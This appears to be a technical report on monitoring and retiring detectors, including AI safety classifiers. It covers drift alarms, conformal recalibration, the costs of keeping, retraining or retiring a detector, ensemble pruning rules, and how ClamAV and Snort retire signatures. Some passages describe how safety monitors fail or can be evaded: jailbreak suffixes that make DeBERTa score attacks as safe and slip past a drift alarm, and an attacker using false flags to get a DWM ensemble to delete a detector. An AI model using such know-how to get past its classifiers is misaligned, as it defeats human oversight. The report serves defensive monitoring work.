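The loss can be any bounded quantity, and the labels can arrive late or in batches. An operator concerned with rare failures can therefore use only real failures and count each miss as a loss of 1, which makes the risk equal to 1 minus recall. But if the holdout sample is small, the test can miss a large drop in recall. Suppose the sample contains 200 real failures, of which the detector missed 10. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, puts U at about 14.6% with a 2.5% chance of error. With a tolerance of 10 points, the alarm would sound only when L passed 24.6%. Recall could fall from 95% to 80% and the test would probably run forever without raising an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend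 tighter bounds that use the variance of the losses, which would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

When live data keeps changing, the test tracks the average risk since monitoring began. If a detector makes errors on 2% of its first 90,000 items and 12% of the next 10,000, the average is only 3%. One solution is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of them does. This procedure will eventually raise a false alarm, so its guarantee concerns the average time until that happens. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another method and shows that the expected delay before an alarm is shorter when the shift increases the risk more.

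These tests still need labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) addresses the same problem by combining a few true labels with many predicted by a model. The method keeps the limit on false alarms and is meant to shorten the delay in detecting a harmful shift. It helps most when the predictions are accurate, and predictions about a new kind of failure may well be poor.

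### Recalibrating a detector

The simplest recalibration applies when only the base rate of failures has changed, so that failures and harmless items each look the same as before. A calibrated score can then be corrected by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the new overall odds of a failure to the old. For example, a score of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. If rare failures become three times as common, the odds become about 3 to 4 and the corrected score is about 0.43. This correction requires an estimate of the new base rate but no new labels for individual items. Podkopaev and Ramdas warn that the assumption that only the base rate has changed is often unrealistic and can't be verified.

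*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) studies a more ambitious, two-part method. The first part is an alarm that needs no labels. It stores 100 or 200 of the classifier's early scores as a reference and compares them with the same number of recent scores, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. To set the alarm level, Leong ran 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest statistic in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

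The second part adjusts the classifier's decisions after an alarm. It uses conformal prediction, which gives each item a set of plausible labels. For each calibration item with a known label, the operator computes 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. The cut-off is roughly the 90th percentile of these numbers. A new item's set includes each label for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the cut-off. The system uses the label if there is only one in the set. If the set contains both labels or neither, the system abstains, and the operator could send the item to a reviewer.

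The set contains the true label at least 90% of the time, as long as new traffic resembles the calibration items. Leong calls this rate coverage. To maintain coverage after a shift, the method gives more weight to calibration items that resemble the new traffic. It estimates these weights by training a logistic regression on the classifier's internal representations to tell old items from new ones. It limits each weight to between 0.1 and 10.

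Leong tested the alarm in 800 configurations, combining four safety classifiers, five kinds of shift, 20 random seeds and two window sizes. The classifiers were Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two smaller models, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation. The alarm worked properly in 694 configurations (86.8%), meaning it sounded after the shift and stayed quiet on a matching stream without one. In the other 106, it sounded too early, on the matching stream, or both. With the smaller window, the average delay was 39.7 items.

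These results come from very large shifts. Each stream consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, nearly all of them harmful. When Leong mixed a constant share of shifted scores into a simulated stream, the KS alarm detected the change 80% of the time only when that share was at least 20%. Two methods that accumulate small deviations lowered this threshold to 4%, after more than 900 items, but that is still forty times the share of a failure class that makes up 0.1% of traffic.

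The alarm can also miss important changes and go off for unimportant ones. On a mix of ordinary prompts, code, creative writing and long conversations, the false alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm level on representative traffic reduced it to 2.6%. In another test, Leong used 22 prompts with attack suffixes optimised to make DeBERTa score them as safe. The alarm on DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, which is unsurprising because successful attacks get the same low scores as harmless prompts. All four classifiers produce a single score, so the alarm could also miss a shift confined to one category of harm.

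The weighting worked well for one classifier, DeBERTa. Its coverage fell from 91% to 39.5% on paraphrased harmful prompts, and the weighting raised it to 78.5%. For the other three classifiers, the weighting added at most 10 points on any shift tested. The logistic regression had separated old items from new ones perfectly, so it gave every calibration item the same minimum weight, which had almost no effect. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions before the regression largely solved this on a set of real jailbreak prompts, raising coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure how much coverage compression restored on the other shifts.

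Leong didn't measure how often the adjusted system abstains, which greatly affects reviewers' workload. A system that returns both labels for every item has 100% coverage but leaves reviewers to decide every item. The calibration items were all harmless and the shifted items all counted as harmful, so the tests changed the mix of labels as well as the wording. Leong evaluated the alarm and the adjustment separately, so how they would perform together is unknown.

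Most operators can decide more reliably by labeling a fresh sample and checking whether the detector still ranks real failures above harmless items. If it does, a new threshold can recover some of the lost recall but will also cause more false alarms. If it doesn't, moving the threshold will mostly add false alarms, and the operator has to choose between retraining the detector and retiring it.

### Comparing the four options by cost

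Suppose a detector costs $70,000 a year to run and review. Each failure that only this detector catches would otherwise cost $10,000. Failures that another detector would have caught anyway don't count. The net value of an option is

net value = (failures only this detector catches × cost per failure) − annual running and review cost − one-off cost

When the detector was new, it caught 20 such failures a year and was worth $130,000. It now catches 5. Suppose retraining would raise that to 15 and cost $30,000, while lowering the threshold would raise it to 10 and cost $5,000 for testing plus $10,000 a year for extra review.

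| Option | Failures only it catches | Losses avoided | Annual cost | One-off cost | Net value in first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 5 | $50,000 | $70,000 | $0 | −$20,000 |
| Recalibrate | 10 | $100,000 | $80,000 | $5,000 | +$15,000 |
| Retrain | 15 | $150,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 | +$50,000 |
| Retire | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An operator who compared only keeping and retiring the detector would retire it and save $20,000, but retraining it would leave them $50,000 better off than retiring it. Keeping the detector as it is would break even at 7 catches a year, and retraining it would break even at 10 catches in the first year.

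Retraining may fail, though. If the retrained detector still caught only 5 failures, the operator would lose $50,000 in the first year, so retraining is worth more than retirement only if its chance of success is above 50%. The operator can lower that threshold to 37.5% by testing the retrained detector before deploying it and retiring it if it is no better, because a failed attempt would then cost only the $30,000.

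The number of catches is uncertain too. If catches occur at random at a steady rate, 5 in one year is compatible with a long-run average of about 1.6 to 11.7 a year. At $10,000 per catch, keeping the detector could be worth between −$54,000 and +$47,000 a year, so one bad year is weak evidence that it no longer pays for itself. The number of failures that only one detector catches is also hard to estimate, and it changes whenever the operator removes another detector from the set.

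The table also leaves out the cost of false alarms to users. If the detector blocks 10,000 legitimate requests a year and each one costs the user or the operator $5, the net value of keeping it falls by another $50,000. With that cost included, retraining would only break even unless it also reduced false alarms.

### Research on when to retrain

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) treats the choice between keeping and retraining a model as a scheduling problem. Its method, CARA, compares two costs for each batch of data. Keeping the old model has a staleness cost, such as the expected number of extra misclassified queries. The cost of retraining is the price of the resources it uses, converted into the same units. A schedule's total cost is the sum of these costs over all batches, and CARA searches for a rule that would have kept this total low on past data.

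Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, use a similar objective. Over T periods, the total cost is

C = eN × (α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each period)

Here, e is the cost of one error, N is the number of items per period, and α is the cost of one retraining divided by eN. For example, if retraining costs $30,000, an error costs $0.30 and the model handles 100,000 items a month, α is 1, which means one retraining costs as much as a month in which the model gets every item wrong.

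They also derive an upper limit on the number of worthwhile retrainings over T periods, T − √(α/L), where L is the largest difference in error rate between two models trained one period apart and tested on the same data. Over 12 monthly periods, with α at 0.9 and L at 0.01, the limit is 2.5, so the best schedule has at most two retrainings. The formula is only a rough guide, because when α is tiny but above zero, the limit is slightly below T even though retraining in every period can be the best schedule.

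Regol and colleagues' method, UPF, uses a simple regression on the results of earlier models to forecast the error rates of the current model and of models that haven't been trained yet. It retrains if the 95th percentile of the total cost is lower with retraining than without. They compared it with ADWIN, CARA and an ideal schedule that uses knowledge of the future, on a dataset of Australian electricity prices.

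| Schedule | Retrainings (α = 0.9) | Total cost (α = 0.9) | Retrainings (α = 0.1) | Total cost (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN, 5% level | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.33 | 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Ideal schedule | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN's drift alarm does not depend on the cost of retraining, so it triggered retraining equally often whether retraining was expensive or cheap. This was too often in the expensive case and far too seldom in the cheap one. An operator who retrains on every drift alarm can likewise retrain too often or too seldom.

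UPF had the lowest cost of the practical methods on six of the seven datasets, measured over a range of values of α. The gain was large on wildlife photographs, where its cost was 3.05 and the next lowest was 3.74. On the dataset closest to a safety problem, which concerns whether Yelp reviews are legitimate, UPF and CARA had nearly the same cost, at 0.1293 and 0.1294. The main experiments also gave the methods several earlier models to learn from, which an operator with a fairly new detector won't have.

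Both approaches need changes before they can inform a decision about a detector of rare failures. Regol and colleagues measured error as the share of items the model got wrong. This measure treats a missed attack like a false alarm and has the same blind spot as DDM. Their framework accepts other bounded losses, so an operator could weight misses much more heavily. Neither approach includes retirement as an option. CARA assigns a newly retrained model a staleness cost of zero by definition, even if the best available model catches almost nothing. An operator who follows such a schedule could keep retraining a detector that isn't worth running.

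### OpenAI's withdrawal of its AI-text classifier

The AI-text classifier that OpenAI withdrew in July 2023 is a rare public case of a company retiring a detector for low accuracy. By OpenAI's published figures, it flagged 26% of AI-written texts and 9% of human-written ones, so a flag multiplied the odds that a text was AI-written by about 2.9. A teacher who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a text was AI-written would be 74% confident after a flag, which is a weak basis for accusing a student of cheating.

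OpenAI had little to gain from recalibrating its detector for AI-written text. It had already set the threshold to keep false positives low. Lowering the threshold would have raised the false positive rate above 9%, and raising it would have reduced the share of AI-written texts caught below 26%. The launch announcement also listed problems that no threshold could fix. The detector was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, performed much worse in languages other than English, and sometimes gave wrong answers with extremely high confidence on texts unlike its training data.

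The case for retraining OpenAI's detector of AI-written text was also weak. The detector had succeeded an earlier classifier and, according to OpenAI, was significantly more reliable on text from recent AI systems, but people could evade it by editing the text. OpenAI said it could retrain such classifiers on successful attacks, but it was unclear whether detection would have an advantage in the long term. Retraining would therefore have been a recurring expense with an uncertain return. Much of the harm from false positives also fell on the people whose writing was flagged, so counting only OpenAI's own losses would have understated the case for retirement.

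OpenAI announced the withdrawal in a note added to the launch announcement. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI removes tool that could detect when a text is written* (2023) reported that the tool was "no longer sufficiently accurate", which suggests its accuracy had fallen. OpenAI's note mentions only a "low rate of accuracy" and gives no new measurements. Its accuracy was already poor at launch, so the tool may never have been accurate enough, even without drift. OpenAI had released it partly to find out whether such imperfect tools were useful.

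When OpenAI retired its AI Text Classifier, users had no replacement. According to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI's AI Text Classifier no longer available*, the tool's page returned a "page not found" message. OpenAI said it was researching better provenance techniques for text, which establish where a text came from, and committed to developing ways for users to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated. A provenance technique can rely on a mark that the AI system adds when it produces the text. Such a technique doesn't have to infer the author from the writing, but it can't identify text from systems that add no mark.

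## Pruning rules for groups of classifiers

Operators usually discard the old version of a detector when they retrain it, but many systems for changing data keep it and add the new one, so that several classifiers vote on each item. Researchers call the group an ensemble and each classifier a member. An ensemble that gains a member with every batch of data would grow without limit, so most systems include a pruning rule, which is a criterion for removing members. The rule largely determines whether the ensemble can still recognise something that hasn't appeared in the data for a while.

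### Why systems keep several classifiers

In *Mining Concept-Drifting Data Streams using Ensemble Classifiers*, Wang, Fan and colleagues explain that retraining on data that go back a long way includes some outdated labels, while retraining on only the latest batch may provide too few examples. In their illustration, the newest of three batches resembles the oldest more than the middle one, so the best training set combines the newest and the oldest, a combination that no age cut-off would select. An ensemble can approximate this choice by training one classifier per batch and giving more weight to those that do well on the newest data.

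Wang and colleagues prove that a weighted ensemble built from the last k batches has an expected error no higher than that of a single classifier trained on all k batches. The proof assumes that the members' errors are independent, that they come only from variance, and that each weight is inversely proportional to the member's expected error. It doesn't show that the ensemble beats a classifier trained on the newest batch alone. After a complete change in the labels, the older members may only increase the ensemble's error.

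Elwell and Polikar (2009), in *Incremental Learning in Nonstationary Environments with Controlled Forgetting*, give two reasons to remove classifiers from a group. Old members take up memory and computing time, and enough outdated members can outvote the current ones. In a group of 25 with equal votes, 13 outdated members are a majority. Weighting the votes reduces this problem, but many outdated members with small weights can still outvote the current ones together.

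The review *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes the usual cycle as training a new classifier on current data, weighting every member of the group by its performance on those data, and removing the members with the lowest weights. Some systems also run an alarm such as ADWIN to detect drift.

### Replacing the weakest member

Street and Kim (2001), in *A streaming ensemble algorithm (SEA) for large-scale classification*, proposed an ensemble with a fixed maximum size. SEA trains a decision tree on each new batch and adds it if there is room. When the ensemble is full, the new tree replaces an existing member only if it performs better on the current batch. All members have equal votes.

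Published accounts differ on which member SEA removes. *Dynamic Weighted Majority* (Kolter and Maloof, 2007) describes SEA as replacing members based on performance, whereas Elwell and Polikar's 2009 paper describes it as deleting the oldest member. The open-source library strlearn removes the least accurate member by default. It is worth checking the code before adopting SEA by name, because the two rules behave very differently when old patterns return.

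Ranking members by accuracy on one batch works badly for rare failures. If 1 item in 1,000 is a real failure, a batch of 250 items has a 78% chance of containing none. In a batch with no failures, a member that never flags anything scores 100%, and any member that raises a false alarm ranks below it.

### Dropping members no better than random guessing

The Accuracy Weighted Ensemble (AWE), which Wang and colleagues introduced, adds an absolute standard. Let S be the newest batch and f_i(x) the probability that member i gives to the correct label of item x. The member's mean squared error is

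MSE_i = (1 / |S|) × Σ (1 − f_i(x))², summed over the items in S

A classifier that guesses according to how common each label is would have the error

MSE_r = Σ p(c) × (1 − p(c))², summed over the labels c

where p(c) is the share of items with label c. The member's weight is

w_i = MSE_r − MSE_i

Accuracy Weighted Ensemble (AWE) sets each member's weight to MSE_r, the mean squared error of a classifier that guesses at random in proportion to the label frequencies, minus the member's own mean squared error. It discards members with a weight of zero or less and keeps the K highest-weighted members of the rest. With two equally common labels, MSE_r is 0.25, which is easy to beat.

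MSE_r is very hard to beat when failures are rare. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it is 0.000999. The detector from the earlier sections has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If it outputs only 0 or 1, it makes 50 misses and 9,990 false alarms in a million items, so its error is 0.01004, about ten times the limit, and AWE would discard it. If the same detector output calibrated probabilities instead, about 8.7% for the items it now flags and 0.005% for the others, its error would be 0.00092 and AWE would keep it.

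For fraud detection, Wang and colleagues measure each member's performance in money instead of squared error. A correct flag earns the value of the transaction minus the cost of investigating it, a false alarm loses that cost, and an unflagged item counts as zero. A member's weight is its total benefit minus that of random guessing. If each caught failure saved $10,000 and each flag cost $5 to review, the detector would earn about $9.4 million more than random guessing on the same million items, so it would easily stay in the group.

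Both versions can discard every member when a batch contains no failures. Batches in Wang and colleagues' experiments ranged from 1,000 to 25,000 records. If 1 in 1,000 records is a failure, 37% of the 1,000-record batches would contain none. If the operator estimates p(c) from such a batch, MSE_r is zero and AWE discards every member. In the money version, no member can earn anything from the batch, so every weight is zero or negative and every member is again discarded. An operator would have to pool labels until each batch contained a reasonable number of failures.

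When failures are rare, selecting members by kappa, as Cano and Krawczyk (2020) do, works better than selecting them by accuracy. Kappa measures agreement with the true labels beyond chance. At a base rate of 0.1%, a detector that never flags anything has 99.9% accuracy but a kappa of zero. The detector with 95% recall has a kappa of about 0.16, so kappa correctly ranks it higher even though its accuracy is only 99.0%.

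AWE was more accurate than SEA in *Comparative study between incremental and ensemble learning on data streams*. With ten members and batches of 500, AWE's accuracy was 92.9% and SEA's was 83.7%. With 30 members and batches of 2,000, the gap narrowed to 5.7 points. AWE also weights its members' votes, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from its pruning rule.

### Deleting members after repeated errors

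Dynamic Weighted Majority (DWM) carries each member's record forward from item to item. Kolter and Maloof's algorithm works as follows:

1. Each member classifies the item. Any member that is wrong has its weight multiplied by β.
2. The ensemble adopts the label with the largest total weight.
3. DWM rescales the weights so that the highest is 1 and deletes every member whose weight is below θ.
4. If the ensemble's own answer was wrong, DWM adds a new member with a weight of 1.
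5. All members then train on the item.

If two members start with equal weights, β = 0.5 and θ = 0.01, DWM keeps a member that has made six more errors than the best member, because its weight is still 0.0156. A seventh extra error lowers the weight to 0.0078, and DWM deletes the member.

Kolter and Maloof tested these settings on a standard artificial problem in which the labelling rule changed twice in 120 examples. By the end of each 40-example stretch, DWM with naive Bayes members was almost as accurate as a naive Bayes classifier trained on that stretch alone. The choice of θ considerably reduced the number of members. Deleting old members didn't reduce accuracy on this stream, which was short and had no returning patterns.

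Seven errors is a small margin for a member that specialises in rare failures. Suppose one member catches every failure but wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, while another catches no failures and wrongly flags 0.2%. If 1 in 1,000 items is a failure, the first makes about 10 errors per 1,000 items and the second about 3. This seven-error gap would lead DWM to delete the first member after roughly 1,000 items, when it would have caught one failure on average.

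DWM can also check members less often. The scikit-multiflow library sets the interval between weight updates to 50 items by default. With that interval, Kolter and Maloof's algorithm counts only errors on every fiftieth item towards deletion. This slows deletion, but 49 of every 50 rare failures then don't affect any member's weight.

Pratama, Pedrycz and Lughofer (2017) modify DWM in *Evolving Ensemble Fuzzy Classifier* so that correct answers raise a member's weight again. With a factor of 0.5, an error halves the weight and a correct answer raises it by half, up to a cap. They did this partly so that members could regain weight when old patterns return. But a member may be deleted before then, because the system removes members with low weights or a high estimated error on new data.

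### Learn++.NSE and the case for keeping every member

Elwell and Polikar's algorithm, Learn++.NSE, trains one classifier per batch and never deletes any. It measures each member's error on the newest batch, with less weight on items that the ensemble already classified correctly. Errors above one half count as one half. The algorithm converts each error ε to ε / (1 − ε) and averages the results over time, with recent batches counting most. The voting weight is

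W = log(1 / average of ε / (1 − ε))

A member with a steady error of 10% gets a weight of 2.2, and a member at 40% gets 0.41. A member at 50% gets zero, so it has no influence on the vote unless its error falls.

In 2009 Elwell and Polikar compared an unpruned group of classifiers with two pruned versions, each limited to 25 members. Age-based pruning removed the oldest member, and error-based pruning removed the one with the highest error on the newest batch. They ran each test with three types of classifier and averaged the results over 50 trials. Snort, an intrusion detection system, also retires rules by age.

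On data from three classes that moved twice around a triangle, age-based pruning often did worse than a single classifier trained on the newest batch, and error-based pruning never did significantly better. The unpruned ensemble significantly outperformed the single classifier, but only on the second trip, when the ensemble's old members became useful again.

The second test used a rotating checkerboard, where a point's label depends on the colour of its square. Each batch had only 25 examples, and the board repeated its positions after half a turn. The unpruned ensemble had the highest accuracy, and its lead over error-based pruning widened in the second half. By then, age-based pruning had deleted every classifier from the first half, and error-based pruning could have kept at most 25 of them.

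The third test used sudden changes with no exact repeats. Error-based pruning recovered fastest and age-based pruning slowest, although the difference between error-based pruning and no pruning was not consistently significant. Both pruning rules remove one member per batch, so the ensembles should lose outdated members at about the same rate. Error-based pruning probably recovers faster than age-based pruning because it removes the most misleading members first.

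Elwell and Polikar concluded that error-based pruning is generally preferable to age-based pruning, and that an operator who even suspects that old patterns will return should keep every classifier. But according to *A Pruning Optimized Fast Learn++NSE Algorithm*, error-based pruning often deletes the newest classifier at the next update, which lowers accuracy. One simple remedy is to exempt new classifiers from pruning for a few batches.

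Elwell and Polikar (2011), in *Incremental Learning of Concept Drift in Nonstationary Environments*, recommended against limiting the number of members. On four versions of the checkerboard, with support vector machines as members, Learn++.NSE was 5.5 to 10.3 points more accurate than SEA. In predicting rain from 50 years of weather records from an air base in Nebraska, it was only 1 point more accurate, at 78.8% against 77.8%. In a timing test on the weather data, Learn++.NSE took 117 seconds and SEA took 12, and Learn++.NSE needs more computation as members accumulate. On this evidence, keeping every member helps a great deal when patterns return exactly and much less on messier real data.

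Elwell and Polikar's comparison with DWM is less informative. Learn++.NSE outscored DWM by 4.6 points on the weather data, but they set DWM's deletion threshold at 0.5, whereas Kolter and Maloof had used 0.01. If β was also 0.5, DWM would have deleted a member after two extra errors instead of seven. Elwell and Polikar suggest that DWM was deleting useful classifiers during quiet periods, which such a strict threshold would make more likely.

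Keeping old members can also slow an ensemble's response to change. *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift* (2026) reports this effect on an artificial stream in which the label depended on the sum of two features. When the relevant features changed, many trees that relied on the old features still had large voting weights from their earlier accuracy, which delayed adaptation. Weights that adjust faster would help, but they would also react more to noise.

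### Recurring concepts and stored classifiers

A recurring concept is a relation between items and labels that disappears and later returns. For example, when the checkerboard rotated at a constant speed, each member's weight in Learn++.NSE fell 100 batches after the member was created, when the colours had swapped places, and peaked at 200 batches, when the original pattern returned. An error-based rule is therefore most likely to delete a member at about 100 batches, halfway to the time when it would be most useful.

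Instead of keeping every old classifier in the vote, a system can store some of them in a pool. *On-device edge learning for IoT data streams* (2025), a survey of learning on small devices, explains that an ensemble without a pool may have to train from scratch when an old concept returns. Retraining wastes computation, and the ensemble makes errors until the new classifiers are ready. Stored classifiers take up memory but need no computing time until the system brings them back.

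The system then has to recognise when an old concept has returned. According to the survey, one approach treats two classifiers as representing the same concept if they make similar predictions over a period of time. Another compares the distances between clusters of data. The first approach is weak for rare failures because two classifiers that differ on only 1 item in 1,000 agree 99.9% of the time, so the system could treat them as duplicates and keep the wrong one.

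### Fixed share

In 1998, Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published a method that lets old members recover without a separate test for whether their concept has returned. It applies to a fixed set of n members. After each item, the method reduces the weights of members that made errors, for example by halving them, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Call the results v_i. Every member then gives up a fraction α of its weight, which the others divide equally:

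new w_i = (1 − α) × v_i + (α / (n − 1)) × (sum of the other members' v)

Even if v_i falls to almost zero, the new weight is at least α / (n − 1). With α = 0.01 and ten members, this minimum is 0.01 / 9, or about 0.0011.

Suppose a member at the floor, with a weight of 0.0011, becomes the only one giving correct answers. The other nine start with nearly all the weight. Ten halvings, one per error, divide their combined weight by 1,024, leaving slightly less than 0.001 before rescaling. The old member therefore outweighs the other nine combined after they have each made roughly ten errors, or slightly sooner because the sharing step also adds to its weight. DWM would already have removed a member with this weight, and the ensemble would have to train a replacement on new examples.

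This protection leaves outdated members little influence. Nine of them at the floor have 1% of the vote between them, so they can't outvote a good one. In Kolter and Maloof's summary of the theory, the method performs almost as well as the best member on each concept, with an extra penalty of log n per concept. Bousquet and Warmuth later showed that if the best members always come from a smaller group of m, the penalty can fall to log m per concept, plus a one-time penalty for finding that group. These results concern total loss, so a method can satisfy them while missing most of a very rare class.

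### Ranking members separately for each class

Ranking members separately on each class protects rare classes more directly. *On-the-Fly Ensemble Pruning in Evolving Data Streams* (Elbasi, Büyükçakır and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called CCRP that does this. CCRP records each member's predictions on the most recent N items. For each class, it sums the squared differences between the member's scores for that class and the true values, which are 1 for items in the class and 0 for all others. It then ranks the members on each class and combines the rankings.

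With K members and L classes, the best member on a class gets K × L points, the second gets K − 1, the third K − 2, and so on. With 20 members and 10 classes, a class winner gets at least 200 points, while a member that comes second on every class gets 190. Class winners therefore rank above members that win no class, and they all survive if the pruned ensemble keeps at least L members.

Elbasi and colleagues tested CCRP on three real and three artificial streams, with 4 to 10 classes and 82,250 to 829,201 items. They applied it to AWE, with up to 20 members, and to GOOWE, with up to 30. GOOWE calculates its voting weights by a geometric method. Whenever an ensemble was full, they pruned it and let it grow again. The memory figures below are average shares of the memory used by the unpruned ensemble.

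| Stream | AWE accuracy, unpruned → pruned | AWE memory | GOOWE accuracy, unpruned → pruned | GOOWE memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover types | 66.1% → 65.9% | 75% | 85.2% → 82.9% | 10% |
| Poker hands | 52.5% → 58.5% | 83% | 71.2% → 65.1% | 14% |
| Rialto | 37.7% → 37.9% | 80% | 42.8% → 42.0% | 55% |
| Moving squares | 47.8% → 53.2% | 71% | 35.4% → 35.9% | 52% |
| Moving RBF | 49.9% → 49.9% | 72% | 43.3% → 39.6% | 19% |
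| Transient chessboard | 14.6% → 14.1% | 71% | 68.5% → 79.1% | 70% |

Pruning reduced memory use by 17% to 90%. The three largest reductions came with accuracy losses of 2.3 to 6.1 points, which Elbasi and colleagues suggest may have occurred because pruning removed old but strong classifiers. The experiment didn't test this explanation, which is consistent with Elwell and Polikar's warning.

In a second test, GOOWE removed one of its ten members at a time, chosen either by CCRP or by GOOWE's own voting weights. CCRP gave higher accuracy on all four streams, by 5.9 points on poker hands, 4.3 on forest cover types, and under 1 on each of the other two. The poker stream has ten classes and the pruned ensemble had only nine members, so CCRP could not guarantee keeping the top classifier for every class on the stream where it gained the most.

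Elbasi and colleagues state that a pruned ensemble keeps its ability to recognise rare classes, but they report only overall accuracy. An ensemble could stop recognising a class that makes up 0.1% of the stream and lose no more than 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy. To support the claim, they would need to report recall for each class before and after pruning.

CCRP's ranking formula can also favour a member that misses rare classes. If the last N items contain no examples of a class, the correct score for that class is always 0, so the member that gives it the lowest scores ranks first, and that member may never recognise the class. This can still happen when there are a few examples. With one failure in 1,000 items, a member that catches it but raises ten false alarms has an error of 10, while a member that never flags anything has an error of 1. CCRP would rank the second member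 best on failures and protect it. An operator could avoid this by ranking members on recall at a fixed false positive rate, using stored past failures as test cases.

### Applying the rules to safety detectors

Most of these methods assume that correct labels arrive soon after the ensemble classifies each item or batch. Rain records provide such labels at no extra cost, but a company that monitors an AI system has to pay reviewers. At two minutes an item, labelling even the smallest AWE batch, 1,000 items, would take 33 hours. Reviewing only the items that the ensemble flags would be cheaper, but it would bias the weights. If one member correctly flags a failure and the others outvote it, nobody reviews the item and the member gets no credit. Its false alarms still count against it whenever the ensemble flags the same items.

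AWE also assumes that the newest labelled batch resembles the items to come. In *On Appropriate Assumptions to Mine Data Streams*, Gao, Fan and Han object that this may be untrue and that we may never know how or when the data will change. According to Elwell and Polikar, this is why Gao and colleagues prefer equal votes. The objection is stronger when attackers choose the next items. An attacker who keeps testing an old method may return to it because the operator has deleted the detector that stopped it, whereas a checkerboard returns to its old position on schedule whether or not the old classifiers still exist.

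Attackers could also exploit the pruning rule by sending harmless messages that only one member of a DWM ensemble flags. Once reviewers have labelled the messages as harmless, as few as seven could be enough to delete that member. Under fixed share, the same messages could lower its weight only to the minimum. Wang and colleagues' fraud data come from people who were trying to avoid detection, but historical records can't show how those people would have responded to a deletion.

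Many safety systems act when any one detector fires, without taking a vote. Outdated members can't outvote the others in such a system, which removes that reason for pruning them, but their false alarms still add up. In a system that does take a weighted vote, keeping an old member may not be enough to catch a failure that only it detects. At the fixed-share floor it has about 0.1% of the vote, so the failure will get through until the other members have made about ten labelled errors. For a severe and rare failure, ten misses may be far too many. An operator could instead send everything the old member flags to reviewers, whatever the outcome of the vote, and accept the extra review time.

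## Signatures and rules that security software retires

The pruning rules for ensembles come from research papers, but several security vendors publish the criteria they use to prune detectors in deployed products. ClamAV's criterion is how often a signature matches, and Snort's are mainly the severity and age of the vulnerability a rule covers. Two other systems, SpamAssassin for spam and ARMS for payment fraud, test their rules on labelled data.

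### ClamAV and match counts

ClamAV first appeared in 2002, and its signature set grew without limit for more than twenty years. On November 18, 2025, ClamAV (2025) announced that Cisco Talos, the security research group behind it, would begin retiring old signatures on December 16. The main reason was the rising cost of distributing the database to a growing number of users. The database also needed more resources than some servers had, and the team expected the change to reduce memory use by up to 25%.

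Talos judges signatures by their matches in its own and its partners' data feeds "over an extended period of time". The announcement doesn't specify the length of that period or a minimum number of matches.

| File | September 2025 | Announced for December | Actual size in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| main.cvd | 163 MB | about 80 MB | 85 MiB |
| daily.cvd | 62 MB | about 22 MB | 22 MiB |

ClamAV (2025) published the actual sizes on December 18. The two files together had shrunk by about half, after accounting for a mebibyte (MiB) being about 5% larger than a megabyte. Neither post includes the number of signatures retired.

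Match counts from these feeds exclude infections on computers the feeds don't cover. Malware aimed at a handful of organisations may never reach Talos or its partners, so zero matches are weak evidence that a rare threat has gone. The counts also don't measure how much damage the malware does. If two signatures match the same file, the match is counted for both, and matches on harmless files are counted too unless somebody checks them.

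In its FAQ, the ClamAV team promises to restore signatures "in a timely fashion" if attackers reuse old malware, and it continues to evaluate how often retired signatures match. This evaluation works like a shadow run and is a sensible safeguard, but the team can respond only after the malware appears in the feeds. Users remain unprotected until the team restores the signature, and it has set no deadline for doing so. An attacker who kept a copy of the September database can also compare it with the December one to see which signatures were removed.

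It is unclear whether any of the retired signatures have been restored. Between the December post and November 18, 2026, ClamAV's blog published four notices about security patches and none about restored signatures, but Talos could have restored some in an ordinary database update without a blog post. ClamAV also said it intended to make the retired signatures available to researchers. When a user on the project's mailing list suggested offering them as an extra database, Brendan Bell replied in *ClamAV Signature Retirement Announcement* that the team was working on a way to provide them, but he gave no date. The blog hasn't announced such a database.

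### Snort and the age of a vulnerability

Snort inspects network traffic and comes with several policies, which are preset lists of rules to enable. The main criterion for including a rule is the severity of the vulnerability it covers, measured from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Cisco gives these cut-offs:

| Policy | Minimum CVSS score | Years covered | Categories exempt from the age limit |
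|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity over Security | 10 | Current year and previous two | None |
| Balanced (default) | 9 | Current year and previous two | Malware command traffic, blacklists, SQL injection, exploit kits |
| Security over Connectivity | 8 | Current year and previous three | Same four as Balanced |

Cisco designed these limits largely to keep its devices fast. It expects a device running the Balanced policy to reach 80% of its rated capacity on a normal network, and it designed the Connectivity policy to favour performance over security. Cisco can therefore drop a rule from a policy while the vulnerability it covers is still dangerous. A fourth policy, Maximum Detection, enables nearly all active rules, but Cisco intends it for testing and tolerates its false positives.

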